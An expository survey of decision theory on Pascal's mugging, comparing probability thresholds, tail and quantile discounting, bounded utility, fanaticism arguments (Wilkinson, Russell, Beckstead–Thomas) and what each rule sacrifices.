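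In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith formalizes a simple version of the rule. You choose a threshold *t*. For each action, you list the possible outcomes and drop any whose probability, given that action, is below *t*. You then divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1, and calculate expected utility. Suppose *t* is one in a billion. If Pascal pays, he has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of getting the reward, and otherwise he loses a wallet worth 1 unit. He excludes the reward from the calculation, the loss gets a probability of 1, and paying has an expected utility of −1 however much the mugger promises.

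### Splitting risks and adding them up

Whether you may ignore a possibility can depend on how you describe it. Martin Smith imagines drilling into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. Suppose he ignores any outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000. If he lists blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10,000 and he has to count it, which may be reason enough not to drill.

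Insisting on the most detailed description doesn't help. The drill could release plaster, wood and concrete in millions of slightly different mixtures, each with a probability below 1 in 15,000. The rule would then drop every outcome, including the harmless ones, and leave nothing to calculate with.

You could instead use a relative threshold and ignore only outcomes that are, say, at least a billion times less probable than the most probable one. This always keeps at least one outcome. But Pascal could describe his evening in so much detail that no version of it had a probability above 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger's reward would then be as probable as any other outcome, and Pascal would have to count it again.

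Small risks can also add up. In a 1777 essay, the naturalist Buffon proposed treating probabilities of 1 in 10,000 as zero. According to its translators, Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he took the figure from his mortality tables. It was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which such a man does not fear. But someone who ran that risk every day for ten years would have about a 31 percent chance of dying. If he treated each day's risk as zero, he would never see a reason to take a pill that removed it for one day.

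The same thing can happen within a single choice. A commenter on Kaj Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* imagines an unhealthy diet that adds one in a million to your risk of each of a million diseases. Each added risk seems negligible, but if the risks are independent, you have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one of the diseases. The commenter also proposes to make money from people who reason this way by running an Inverse Lottery. Ten thousand people take tickets, and each gets $1 except for one randomly chosen person, who has to pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will think the ticket is a free dollar, and the organizer makes $10,001.

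In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that a probability threshold can lead you to ignore a death that is certain to happen. Suppose a policy is sure to kill exactly one person in a city of ten million, but nobody knows whom. Each resident's risk is one in ten million, so a regulator who compared each resident's risk with a threshold of one in a million would ignore every one of them.

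The obvious reply is to pool the risks before comparing them with the threshold, but it isn't clear how widely to pool them. If everyone on Earth were mugged daily for eighty years, the chance that at least one mugger was a real Operator would be about 2 percent. Humanity would then have to take the muggers' offers seriously, and by expected utility it should pay them.

A threshold also makes nearly equal probabilities count very differently. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1.01 in a million chance of a trillion happy days is worth about a million days, while a 0.99 in a million chance is worth nothing. A gradual cutoff would not fix this. As one of Sotala's commenters points out, an enormous prize still outweighs everything else until its weight falls almost to zero, so your behaviour still changes suddenly, but at a lower probability.

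Ignoring probabilities below a threshold erases differences that should matter. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that you become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of a bad outcome and an equal risk of a far worse one. You could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but a one-penny difference between the options would remove the tie. As Kaczmarek summarizes it, Yoaav Isaacs's 2016 objection to Nicholas Smith's view is that people who neglect small probabilities will accept arbitrarily high stakes for arbitrarily little reward. For example, they would accept a nine in ten million chance that everyone on Earth is tortured in exchange for a penny.

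### Trimming the extremes

A more promising version, tail discounting, considers all the possible outcomes of an action together. It lines them up from worst to best and gives each a stretch of the line equal to its probability. It then ignores, for example, the worst 0.01 percent and the best 0.01 percent of the line, and calculates expected utility from the rest. Christian Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers this an improvement because it no longer matters how finely the outcomes are divided. Deaths from blue and brown asbestos lie together at the bad end of the line, and only their combined probability matters. Bernoulli had done something similar when he added up the chances of all the prizes above 20 coins.

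Tail discounting also limits how much risk you can ignore in total, provided you consider your whole future at once. After the total risk of disaster passes 0.01 percent, any further risk counts in full.

However, trimming doesn't protect Pascal if the prize is already fairly likely. Suppose he has an even chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, and the mugger offers to raise that chance by 10⁻¹⁶ in return for his wallet. The change falls in the middle of the line, which he hasn't trimmed, so it is worth 100 days to him and he pays. Tarsney thinks nearly all practical cases are like this. Your candidate might win without your vote, and humanity might survive without your donation to prevent pandemics. Your vote or donation slightly changes a probability that was already substantial.

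Tarsney describes a further version, quantile discounting, that covers these cases. You compare the lines for two options point by point. If the first option is better only along a tiny stretch, no longer than some threshold, and the second is better along a stretch longer than another threshold, you choose the second. The size of the difference at any point doesn't matter. If Pascal pays the mugger, he does better only along a stretch of 10⁻¹⁶ near the middle of the line, where he gets the prize instead of nothing. Everywhere else he is worse off by one wallet, so he refuses.

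This removes the dependence on how you divide outcomes and the vulnerability to small changes in middling probabilities, but small risks can still add up. Pascal could keep accepting a tiny extra chance of disaster for a small gain until disaster was certain. Tarsney shows that his preferences would then form a cycle, although if he ignored only differences below 10⁻¹⁵, the cycle could be at least 10¹⁵ choices long.

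Cibinel (2023) argues in *A Dilemma for Nicolausian Discounting* that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either gives fanatical verdicts of its own, as tail discounting does, or produces circular preferences. Varying the threshold by context doesn't avoid the dilemma.

### Paying to remove a choice

Someone with circular preferences might pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Kosonen examines a way to exploit discounters that doesn't require their preferences to be circular. It relies on their violation of independence, the axiom that if you prefer one prospect to another, you should also prefer any given chance of the first to the same chance of the second.

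Suppose you ignore probabilities below one in a million, and you enter a draw that you have a 1 in 100 chance of winning. The winner chooses between 1,000 happy days for certain and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a trillion happy days. If you win, you will choose the long shot, because its probability is above your threshold and its expected value is ten million days. Before the draw, though, your overall chance of the trillion days is only one in ten million, so you ignore it. You can foresee that if you win, you will choose something you now count as worthless, so you give up one happy day to have the organizer remove the choice and fix the prize at 1,000 days.

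But if you had kept the choice and taken the 1,000 days yourself, you would have been a day better off whether or not you won the draw. The same argument works against tail discounting, because before the draw you trim the part of the line where the trillion days lie, but afterwards you keep most of it.

Kosonen discusses several ways to avoid the loss. One is resolute choice, which here means deciding before the draw to take the 1,000 days and sticking to that decision if you win. You would have to turn down an option that by then seemed ten thousand times better, much as an updateless agent keeps to a policy that no longer looks best. Another is self-regulation, which means looking ahead and avoiding choices that would leave you needlessly worse off by your own standards. She still considers this kind of exploitation a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities.

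### Ignoring the abnormal

Martin Smith doubts that probability is the right test of what to ignore. He would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, even though he might kill someone on the way. He would not get the same painkillers by entering an innocent person in a lottery that would kill them if their ticket were drawn. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill anyone than the drive is, so any probability threshold that lets him ignore the risk of the drive also lets him ignore the risk of the lottery.

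Smith's explanation is that a death on the drive would be abnormal, because something would have to go wrong, such as the brakes failing or a person running into the road. The fatal ticket could come up as easily as any other, and would need no special explanation if it did. He proposes that you may ignore outcomes that would need enough special explanation, given your evidence, and should weigh the rest by their probabilities. It would take a great deal of explaining if a stranger in an alley really could grant 10¹⁸ happy days, so Pascal may ignore that possibility. He may also consider it, because Smith doesn't require anyone to ignore abnormal outcomes.

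This solves the worst of the asbestos problem. To explain why the drill released blue or brown dust, you only have to explain one of the colours, so "blue or brown" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal colour. So if you have to count an outcome, you have to count at least one of the parts you split it into. Splitting can still change the calculation, but Smith proves that beyond some level of detail it makes no further difference.

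The theory still has trouble with small risks that add up, as Smith shows with a damaged building whose roof rests on 20 supports and will fall if any of them fails. Each support has passed careful tests, so it would be abnormal for any particular one to fail, and by the same reasoning just as abnormal for at least one of them to fail. You could then ignore the possibility of a collapse when deciding whether to live there. Yet if each support had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the roof would have an 18 percent chance of falling. Smith left this case unsolved, but later argued in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) that reinterpreting the theory can partly meet the objection that risks add up.

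Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the most abnormal dangers are sometimes the worst. For example, building materials rarely give off much radon, a radioactive gas, but high levels are deadly. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that what counts as abnormal depends on your evidence. If you know only that radon levels are low on average, a high level in one batch needs no special explanation, so you have to consider it. If the batch had passed a thorough test, a high level would need explaining and you might be allowed to ignore it. He accepts that this sometimes means ignoring a catastrophe, such as the nuclear war that Balfour's Pascal might start by driving to the wrong grocery shop, and thinks that is the right result.

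Under this theory, however, Pascal still can't ignore a tiny chance of winning an honest lottery. Suppose an angel he trusts completely offers him one of 10¹⁶ tickets in exchange for his wallet, and a fair draw will award the holder of one ticket 10¹⁸ happy days. It would be as normal for his ticket to win as for any other, so he has to count the prize and should buy the ticket.

### Ignoring the outlandish

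Kaczmarek thinks people should sometimes accept long shots. He compares a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles with a shifty man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by casting a spell. Both want only your pocket change. Even if the two offers had the same expected value, Kaczmarek would accept the warlord's and refuse the other. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it fits what he knows about the world, while interdimensional magic would force him to abandon his best understanding of it.

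He first suggests that you may ignore an outcome if it would require a big enough change to your model of the world, especially to the laws of nature. Ten heads in a row is improbable but requires no such change. But people can be unsure which model is correct. String theory and loop quantum gravity are rival theories of how gravity works at the smallest scales. Suppose you think they are equally likely, and you have built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is. On a scale where 100 is far-fetched, the destruction of the world scores 1 under string theory and 100 under loop quantum gravity, for an average of 50.5. That still seems fairly far-fetched, but you obviously shouldn't ignore an even chance of destroying the world.

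Averaging can also lead you to act entirely on a theory you hardly believe. In another of Kaczmarek's examples, you give 49 percent credence to a theory that favours event A, 49 percent to one that favours event C, and 2 percent to one that favours event B. Events A and C each score 1 under their own theory and 200 under the other two, so each averages about 102. Event B scores 1 under its own theory and 100 under the other two, so it averages about 98. If you may ignore any event that averages above 100, you can ignore A and C and act as if B were certain.

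Kaczmarek therefore revises the principle. An outcome is outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that you scarcely believe, and your total credence in those models is tiny. The magic spell is outlandish by this test, but the snow and the garage device are not. He thinks you may ignore outlandish outcomes, but he is inclined to let people take a chance on them.

Kaczmarek's proposal brings back a probability threshold but applies it to theories of how the world works instead of to individual events. Since he counts the unlikely theories together, you can't make one negligible by splitting it into many versions. The proposal also avoids the trouble that Yudkowsky's Muggle had with the physicist's equations, because you can keep updating your credence in a theory while ignoring it in your decisions, then count it once the evidence is good enough. Kaczmarek doesn't say how small the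 tiny share has to be.

### Where could a threshold come from?

In October 2025 the LessWrong user mhampton collected possible answers in *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, including one from Sotala. If you take a bet many times, your average winnings will probably come close to its expected value, and Sotala thinks this is part of what justifies using expected value. He suggests ignoring any probability so small that you would expect it to pay off less than once over all the deals you could make in your life. For example, if you could accept one offer like the mugger's every second for 60 years, you would make about 1.9 billion deals. If each had a 10⁻²¹ chance of success, the chance that none would pay off is 0.999999999998.

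But most people can also expect less than one serious car crash in their lives, and Sotala recognizes that under his rule they would not wear seat belts. He considers lowering the limit from one expected occurrence to, say, 0.001, but he has no principled way to choose the number. A commenter adds that someone who expects to live to 80 could let a disaster expected every 79.99 years dominate their life but would ignore one expected every 80.01 years. The answer also depends on whose lifetime you use. As mhampton points out, an altruist might want people to make bets that will bring benefits only after many generations.

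The survey also discusses a proposal from Tarsney's earlier work. You are usually very uncertain how much good the world will contain whatever you do, and this uncertainty can outweigh the effect of a long shot. A long shot with a higher expected value may then no longer give you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value as the alternative does, and Tarsney holds that you may turn it down. He has suggested a practical probability threshold of around one in a billion. His proposal would allow Pascal to refuse the mugger without requiring him to. It doesn't apply to people who care only about the difference they make themselves.

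Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this can be a good reason to round their probabilities down to zero. Pascal certainly didn't measure his 10⁻¹⁶. But if he can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁶ from zero on his evidence, he may not be able to distinguish it from 10⁻¹² either, which would be a reason to round up. The precision you can justify also varies with the subject. mhampton notes that Yudkowsky doubts anyone can be 99.99 percent sure that 53 is prime, yet is willing to put the chance that a random person is a Matrix Lord below 1 in 10¹⁸.

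A commenter on the survey suggests avoiding a threshold by using the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet if you want your wealth to grow as fast as possible over many bets. If you have a probability *p* of winning *k* times your stake, you should bet a fraction *p* − (1 − *p*)/*k* of your wealth. This is never more than *p*, however large *k* is, so someone who gives the mugger a one in a trillion chance should risk at most a trillionth of their wealth. A second commenter explains that the criterion doesn't protect you from threats, because it in effect maximizes the expected logarithm of your wealth, which has no lower limit. If a mugger threatens to leave you with one part in a googolplex of your money, by this criterion you should hand over 90 percent of it to avoid even a one in a trillion chance that he is serious.

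The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, thought there would usually be no good theoretical reason to set a threshold at 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰. Martin Smith suggests working backwards from our judgments about particular cases. It seems right to look before crossing a road, which guards against a risk of about 5 in a million, and right to refuse Bostrom's mugger at 10⁻¹⁶. Any threshold between those two figures fits both judgments, but that range also includes the 10⁻¹⁵ chance that Balfour's Pascal would save humanity by buying a pint and the 10⁻¹² chance that a £2 donation to pandemic prevention would do so. Under a threshold of 10⁻¹³, he should refuse the pint and consider the donation, but the only reason given so far for choosing that threshold is that it produces those answers.

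## What must any rule that refuses the mugger give up?

A threshold picked to fit a few cases looks arbitrary, but rules without one have drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas proved that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. One is fanaticism. Someone who avoids it by refusing the mugger no matter what he promises must accept at least one of the other two.

### Fifty thousand trades

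You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

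Every trade looked like a good one, yet together they exchanged a certain year for almost certain death. There are three ways to respond:

- **Fanaticism** (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness) accepts the final ticket. For any finite prize *x*, however good, and any probability *p* above zero, some finite prize *y* is so large that *y* with probability *p* is better than *x* for certain.
- **Timidity** refuses one of the trades. However strictly you define a slight drop in probability, there is some prize *x* and some slight drop from *p* to *q* such that no finite prize with probability *q* is better than *x* with probability *p*.
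- **Intransitivity** approves of every trade but not of the result. There are gambles A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

Any rule must be timid, fanatical or intransitive. If it isn't timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Finitely many slight drops can take the probability from 1 down to any *p*, however small. (No limit above *p* can stop them, because once the probability is close enough to the limit, one more slight drop reaches it and the next goes below.) If "better than" is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the first, which is fanaticism.

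Someone who would not give up a happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any number of happy days rejects fanaticism, and so must be timid or intransitive. But a fanatic can still refuse the mugger by lowering the prior as the promise grows, because fanaticism concerns a probability that stays fixed while the prize increases.

The two main ways of refusing the mugger would have you stop trading at very different points. With a bounded utility function such as Baker's curve, which levels off at 100 units, you would stop after the third trade. You would keep a 99.7 percent chance of 1,000 years, worth 99.7 units, rather than trade it for a 99.6 percent chance of 10,000 years, worth 99.6. If you instead ignored probabilities below one in a billion, you would stop after 20,712 trades, when your ticket had almost exactly a one in a billion chance of working.

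Barrett (2024), in *In Defense of Moderation*, answers the charge that any such stopping point is arbitrary. He favours ignoring tiny probabilities, and he thinks the boundary between negligible and non-negligible ones is vague, like that between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet one grain isn't a heap. Similarly, no single trade seems to make the chance negligible, although the last ticket's chance clearly is negligible. This vagueness explains why we can't find the bad trade, but it doesn't help much on the deathbed. Someone with a vague threshold near one in a billion would still make about 20,000 trades and almost certainly die that night.

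### Wilkinson's case for paying

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism about moral value. In its main example, you can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of making infinitely many blissful lives possible.

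Wilkinson shares the intuition that you should save the person, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much weight. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. He also answers Monton's objection that a human life is too short for such gambles to succeed. That may be a good reason to be cautious with your own happiness, but how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, and if enough of them take such gambles, some will succeed.

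His first argument for fanaticism is a version of the devil's trades. It relies only on transitivity and the premise that a large enough prize can always make up for a slight loss of probability. He concedes that someone might find it easier to reject that premise than to accept fanaticism, so he looks for further problems with rejecting it.

One involves scale. If one gamble is at least as good as another, Wilkinson thinks it should remain so when you multiply every prize in both by the same number. Ten lives are worth ten times as much as one, so the larger choice is just ten copies of the smaller. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has some certain good that a particular long shot never beats, however large its prize. There are then two possibilities:

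- The long shot does beat some smaller certain good. Multiplying all the prizes by the same number then reverses the ranking. On Baker's curve, an even chance of 1,000 years is worth 50 units and beats 10 certain years, worth 9.97. With ten times as many years on both sides, the gamble is still worth 50 but the certain years are worth 76.2.
- The long shot beats no certain good at all, not even a happy second. Then, somewhere between the long shot's probability and certainty, there are two probabilities as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one beats even a happy second at the higher one. A sharp threshold has this effect.

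Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism. The first is easier to accept for your own happy years than for other people's lives, because each extra year of your own may matter less than the last.

### Should ancient Egypt matter?

His other arguments use stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. For example, a coin toss that pays $10 or $5 dominates one that pays $9 or $4, even if the two use different coins. Almost everyone accepts that a dominating gamble is better, including people who reject expected utility.

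Wilkinson objects that refusing long shots can make a choice between two gambles depend on events that neither gamble affects. This violates separability, the principle that adding the same background to both gambles shouldn't change which is better. A similar, older objection to judging the world by its average happiness is that whether you should have a child would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

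Barrett illustrates the argument with a long shot that has a one in five chance, to keep the table short. The columns are five equally likely possibilities, and the numbers are happy lives:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot + background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
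| Sure thing + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In both of the last two rows, 1, 2, 3 and 4 lives each have a one-fifth chance. The remaining fifth brings 1,000 lives with the long shot and 5 with the sure thing, so the long shot with the background dominates the sure thing with the background. By separability, the long shot is also better without the background.

The same construction works for Bostrom's mugger. If there are 10¹⁶ equally likely possibilities, the mugger keeps his word in one of them, and the background runs from 0 to 10¹⁶ − 1 happy days, then paying dominates refusing once he offers more than 10¹⁶ days. Expected value also begins to favour paying at that point.

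### The trouble with separability

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that the argument's premises can't all be true if the number of happy lives is all that matters and has no limit. He builds on a result that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2009 and that Zachary Goodsell later applied to population ethics.

A simple version uses one coin and a St. Petersburg game with prizes in happy lives. Gamble H lets you play the game if the coin lands heads and gives you nothing if it lands tails. Gamble T does the reverse. They offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good.

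Now suppose there is also a background in a distant galaxy that always has the same result as H. If you choose H, heads gives double the St. Petersburg prize and tails gives nothing, so you have a ½ chance of 0 lives, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. If you choose T, exactly one game takes place however the coin lands, so you have a ½ chance of 2 lives, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. T with the background is therefore better than H with the background, because it gives a ½ chance of 2 lives instead of 0 and is otherwise the same. But separability implies that they should be equally good.

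Someone could keep separability by denying that unlimited good in one place can make up for losses in another. Russell describes a theory that adds together two bounded utility functions, one for what happens nearby and one for what happens far away. This theory satisfies separability and stochastic dominance, and it isn't fanatical. But once the utility from far away is close to its upper bound, no improvement there can compensate for a large loss nearby.

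Or you could restrict separability to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes. The argument for fanaticism still works, because the five-column table requires only this restricted principle, but the case of H and T no longer causes a contradiction. Russell doubts that there is a good reason to accept only the restricted principle. The reason for accepting separability was that faraway events are irrelevant, and that applies equally to a faraway St. Petersburg game.

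### A more careful Egyptology argument

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, agrees that unrestricted separability fails. He also rejects restricting it to finite backgrounds, because your choice today could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg game. He proposes that separability should hold whenever the background is probabilistically independent of your options, meaning that learning the outcome of one wouldn't change the probabilities for the other. The new principle doesn't apply to H and T, because the same coin determines both the background and your prize.

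It doesn't apply to the five-column table either, so Wilkinson needs a different background. He uses a Cauchy curve, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values much more likely. Suppose you count everyone's happy days equally, and your uncertainty about the world's background total follows a Cauchy curve with half its probability within 10¹⁶ days of the middle. If you keep your wallet, you add one day whatever happens. That day lifts the total to the middle value only if the background falls less than a day short, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. If you pay Bostrom's mugger, there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of adding 10¹⁸ days, which would make up the shortfall nearly half the time. Paying therefore raises the chance of reaching the middle value by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Paying also gives a better chance of reaching every other total, so it dominates keeping your wallet, and by the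 new principle it must be better without the background too.

Wilkinson thinks a principle about learning supports this kind of separability. If you found out how good life in ancient Egypt was, you would face the same two options whatever you learned, with the same amount of value added to every outcome of both. If the first option would be better whatever you learned, it should be better now. This "same-but-shifted" principle doesn't apply to the comparisons between St. Petersburg games that cause trouble for fanatics, because in those comparisons each thing you could learn would leave you with a different pair of options.

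The defence avoids the contradiction, but it proves much more than fanaticism. Whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes it dominate, so anyone who accepts the principle must give up nearly all aversion to risk. Barrett also objects that the principle rarely applies in practice. Nobody can be certain that life in ancient Egypt was independent of the outcomes of our choices, since both may depend on unknown facts about physics, human nature or even karma.

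### Changing your mind in advance

Another argument in Wilkinson's 2022 paper replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. Suppose you reject the long shot considered alone, but your uncertainty about the Indus Valley makes the long shot dominate the sure thing. You could spend years finding out exactly how much value that civilization contained. Whatever you found, you would add the same known amount to both original options and go back to rejecting the long shot. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to favour an option now when you know that you would change your mind whatever you discovered.

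Russell calls the underlying principle Negative Reflection. If one option would not be better than another given any answer to some question, it is not better now. But fanatics violate this principle too. They value a suitable St. Petersburg game above every prize it could pay, as Lin did. A second, independent game that pays slightly more is better than the first by stochastic dominance. Yet once a fanatic learns what the second game has paid, they prefer the first, whatever the result. Negative Reflection and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so no sound argument for fanaticism can use both as premises.

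A weaker premise can still lead to a kind of fanaticism. The form of the sure-thing principle that Russell uses lets you ignore any event in which two options are equally good, and it causes no trouble with infinite games. He combines it with stochastic dominance and the premise that adding a known background to both options never changes their ranking. With further assumptions about which outcomes can be compared, he proves that you must be fanatical about either gains or losses.

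One of his examples shows why. It sets the utility of *n* happy lives at −2⁻ⁿ, so that no lives are worth −1, one life −½, two lives −¼, and so on towards 0. Adding a life to every outcome halves every utility, which leaves all rankings unchanged. Someone with these utilities refuses a mugger who promises lives, because no promise can be worth more than 1 unit times its probability. But the same formula has to apply when unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, or adding a life could change the rankings. One net unhappy life is then worth −2, ten are worth −1,024, and there is no lower limit. A mugger who makes a threat, as Yudkowsky's did, will therefore succeed.

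Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent view very strange. One advantage of fanaticism was that it followed from simple, general principles. His results remove much of that advantage, because fanatics must restrict those principles to avoid contradiction, while some theories with bounded utility can accept them without restriction.

### Leaving the choice open

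If dominance is the only uncontroversial principle here, a rule could require nothing else. Tarsney's earlier proposal takes this approach, so it lets you turn down a long shot that doesn't dominate the alternative. For most ordinary gambles, wide enough uncertainty about the rest of the world makes the option with the higher expected value dominate, so you must take it whatever your attitude to risk. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is enough to make dominance require many long shots whose probability is above his threshold of one in a billion.

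The same reasoning could require an altruist to pay Bostrom's mugger. The altruist's uncertainty would need a spread of 10¹⁶ happy days, which is about 27 trillion years, or the lifetimes of some 400 billion people. Someone unsure how many planets have life might easily be that uncertain. If the altruist's credence were 10⁻³⁰, the spread would have to be 100 trillion times as wide, however much the mugger offered.

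Tarsney later gave a different reason for leaving some choices open, based on what goes wrong if you refuse every long shot. He considers someone who always prefers a certain improvement, such as an extra happy day, to a tiny shift of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is and however likely it was already. This conflicts with three weak principles:

- For any outcome, there is a better one and a worse one.
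- If one outcome is better than another, you should prefer the first for certain to the second for certain.
- Your preferences shouldn't run in a circle.

His proof works for any size of shift, so a shift of one quarter will do as an illustration. The columns are four equally likely possibilities, and the numbers are happy days:

| Gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
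| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each row after A adds one day to every column of the previous row, then subtracts five days from one column. Someone who always values the certain extra day over avoiding the possible five-day loss prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and E to D. But A gives five days for certain and E gives four, so they must also prefer A to E. Quantile discounting produces preference cycles like this one.

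Bounded utility avoids circular preferences, so it must sometimes favour long shots. Suppose you will get 1,000 happy years unless a one in a million accident leaves you with none, and you can either remove that risk or have one extra year whatever happens. On Baker's curve, removing the risk is worth 0.0001 units, while the extra year is worth only about 0.000001 because you are already so close to the bound. You would therefore give up a certain year for an average gain of a thousandth of a year. Even someone who maximized their expected number of years would take the extra year.

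Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow incomplete preferences rather than adopt the opposite requirement. For some pairs of gambles, you would then neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. This lets you refuse a long shot without being required to, provided you treat your choices as commitments. For example, you could trade A for B, B for C and C for D, each time coming to regard the new gamble as at least as good as the old one. You would then regard D as at least as good as A, so if you were offered E, which is worse than A, you would turn it down. Tarsney claims only to have shown that one can reject fanaticism without making cyclic choices, not to have answered the arguments for it.

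Incomplete preferences, like fanaticism, violate Negative Reflection. Russell illustrates this with a choice between a wilderness hike and a one-person show. You prefer neither, and adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't change that. Now suppose one ticket gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads and the show if it lands tails, while another gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first ticket dominates, so you should prefer it. Yet whichever way the coin lands, you will then have no preference between what the two tickets give you.

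### Counting only the difference you make

Barrett thinks people should refuse long shots, and that the arguments against doing so either apply only to some ways of refusing or apply to fanatics as well. He is drawn to a view he calls difference-making discounting, on which you compare each option with what would happen anyway and ignore tiny chances of making an enormous difference.

For example, suppose a charity will certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. If there is already a 1 percent chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever you do, tail discounting no longer excludes the research, because a 1 percent chance is too large to discount. Difference-making discounting still excludes it, because your chance of making the difference is only 10⁻¹⁸.

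This view also preserves what Barrett considers the real motive for separability. Your ranking never depends on what happens in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy, because you subtract everything you can't affect before comparing your options. But the view gives up stochastic dominance. If the background in the five-column table is fixed whatever you do, and you would refuse the long shot on its own, you also refuse it when it gives better chances overall. Barrett finds this acceptable, though he admits that others may not. It looks like a serious loss to someone who cares how well things go, and not just about their own contribution.

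A trader can also exploit the view, because each trade changes what would happen anyway. Barrett's example has a threshold of 5 percent. You start with a certain $1 million and swap it for a 95 percent chance of $1 million plus a certain $50, ignoring the 5-point drop. You then swap that for a 90 percent chance of $1 million plus a certain $100, again ignoring the 5-point drop. The trader then offers you the original million back, and you accept because you can't ignore a 10-point difference. If you paid a small fee for each trade, you now have what you started with, minus three fees.

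Barrett replies that fanatics are worse off, because someone like Lin would pay any finite sum to swap a St. Petersburg ticket whose result she knows for a ticket to a new game. The two problems are hard to compare because a fanatic can lose far more, but only to someone who can offer an infinite game, while a discounter can lose to anyone offering ordinary bets.

He also points out that, with some minimal further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good. Nobody can be certain that infinite value is out of reach, so the fanatic should spend their life looking for actions that make it very slightly more likely. As in Pascal's Wager, they would give up the wallet, or anything else, for a better chance of heaven.

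The table below assumes that Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise stays at 10⁻¹⁶ however much he promises.

| Rule | Does Pascal pay? | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without a bound | Yes, if the promise is large enough | Negative Reflection, and separability for some infinite gambles |
| Expected utility with a low enough bound | No | Some trades of a slightly lower chance for a far larger prize |
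| Tail discounting | No, unless the prize was already fairly likely | Separability, even for finite gambles |
| Difference-making discounting | No | Stochastic dominance |
| Always preferring a certain gain to a tiny shift in probability | No | Preferences that never run in a circle |
| Stochastic dominance alone | He may do either, unless background uncertainty makes paying dominate | A ranking of every pair of gambles |
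| Incomplete preferences with commitments | He may do either, if his past choices allow it | A ranking of every pair of gambles |
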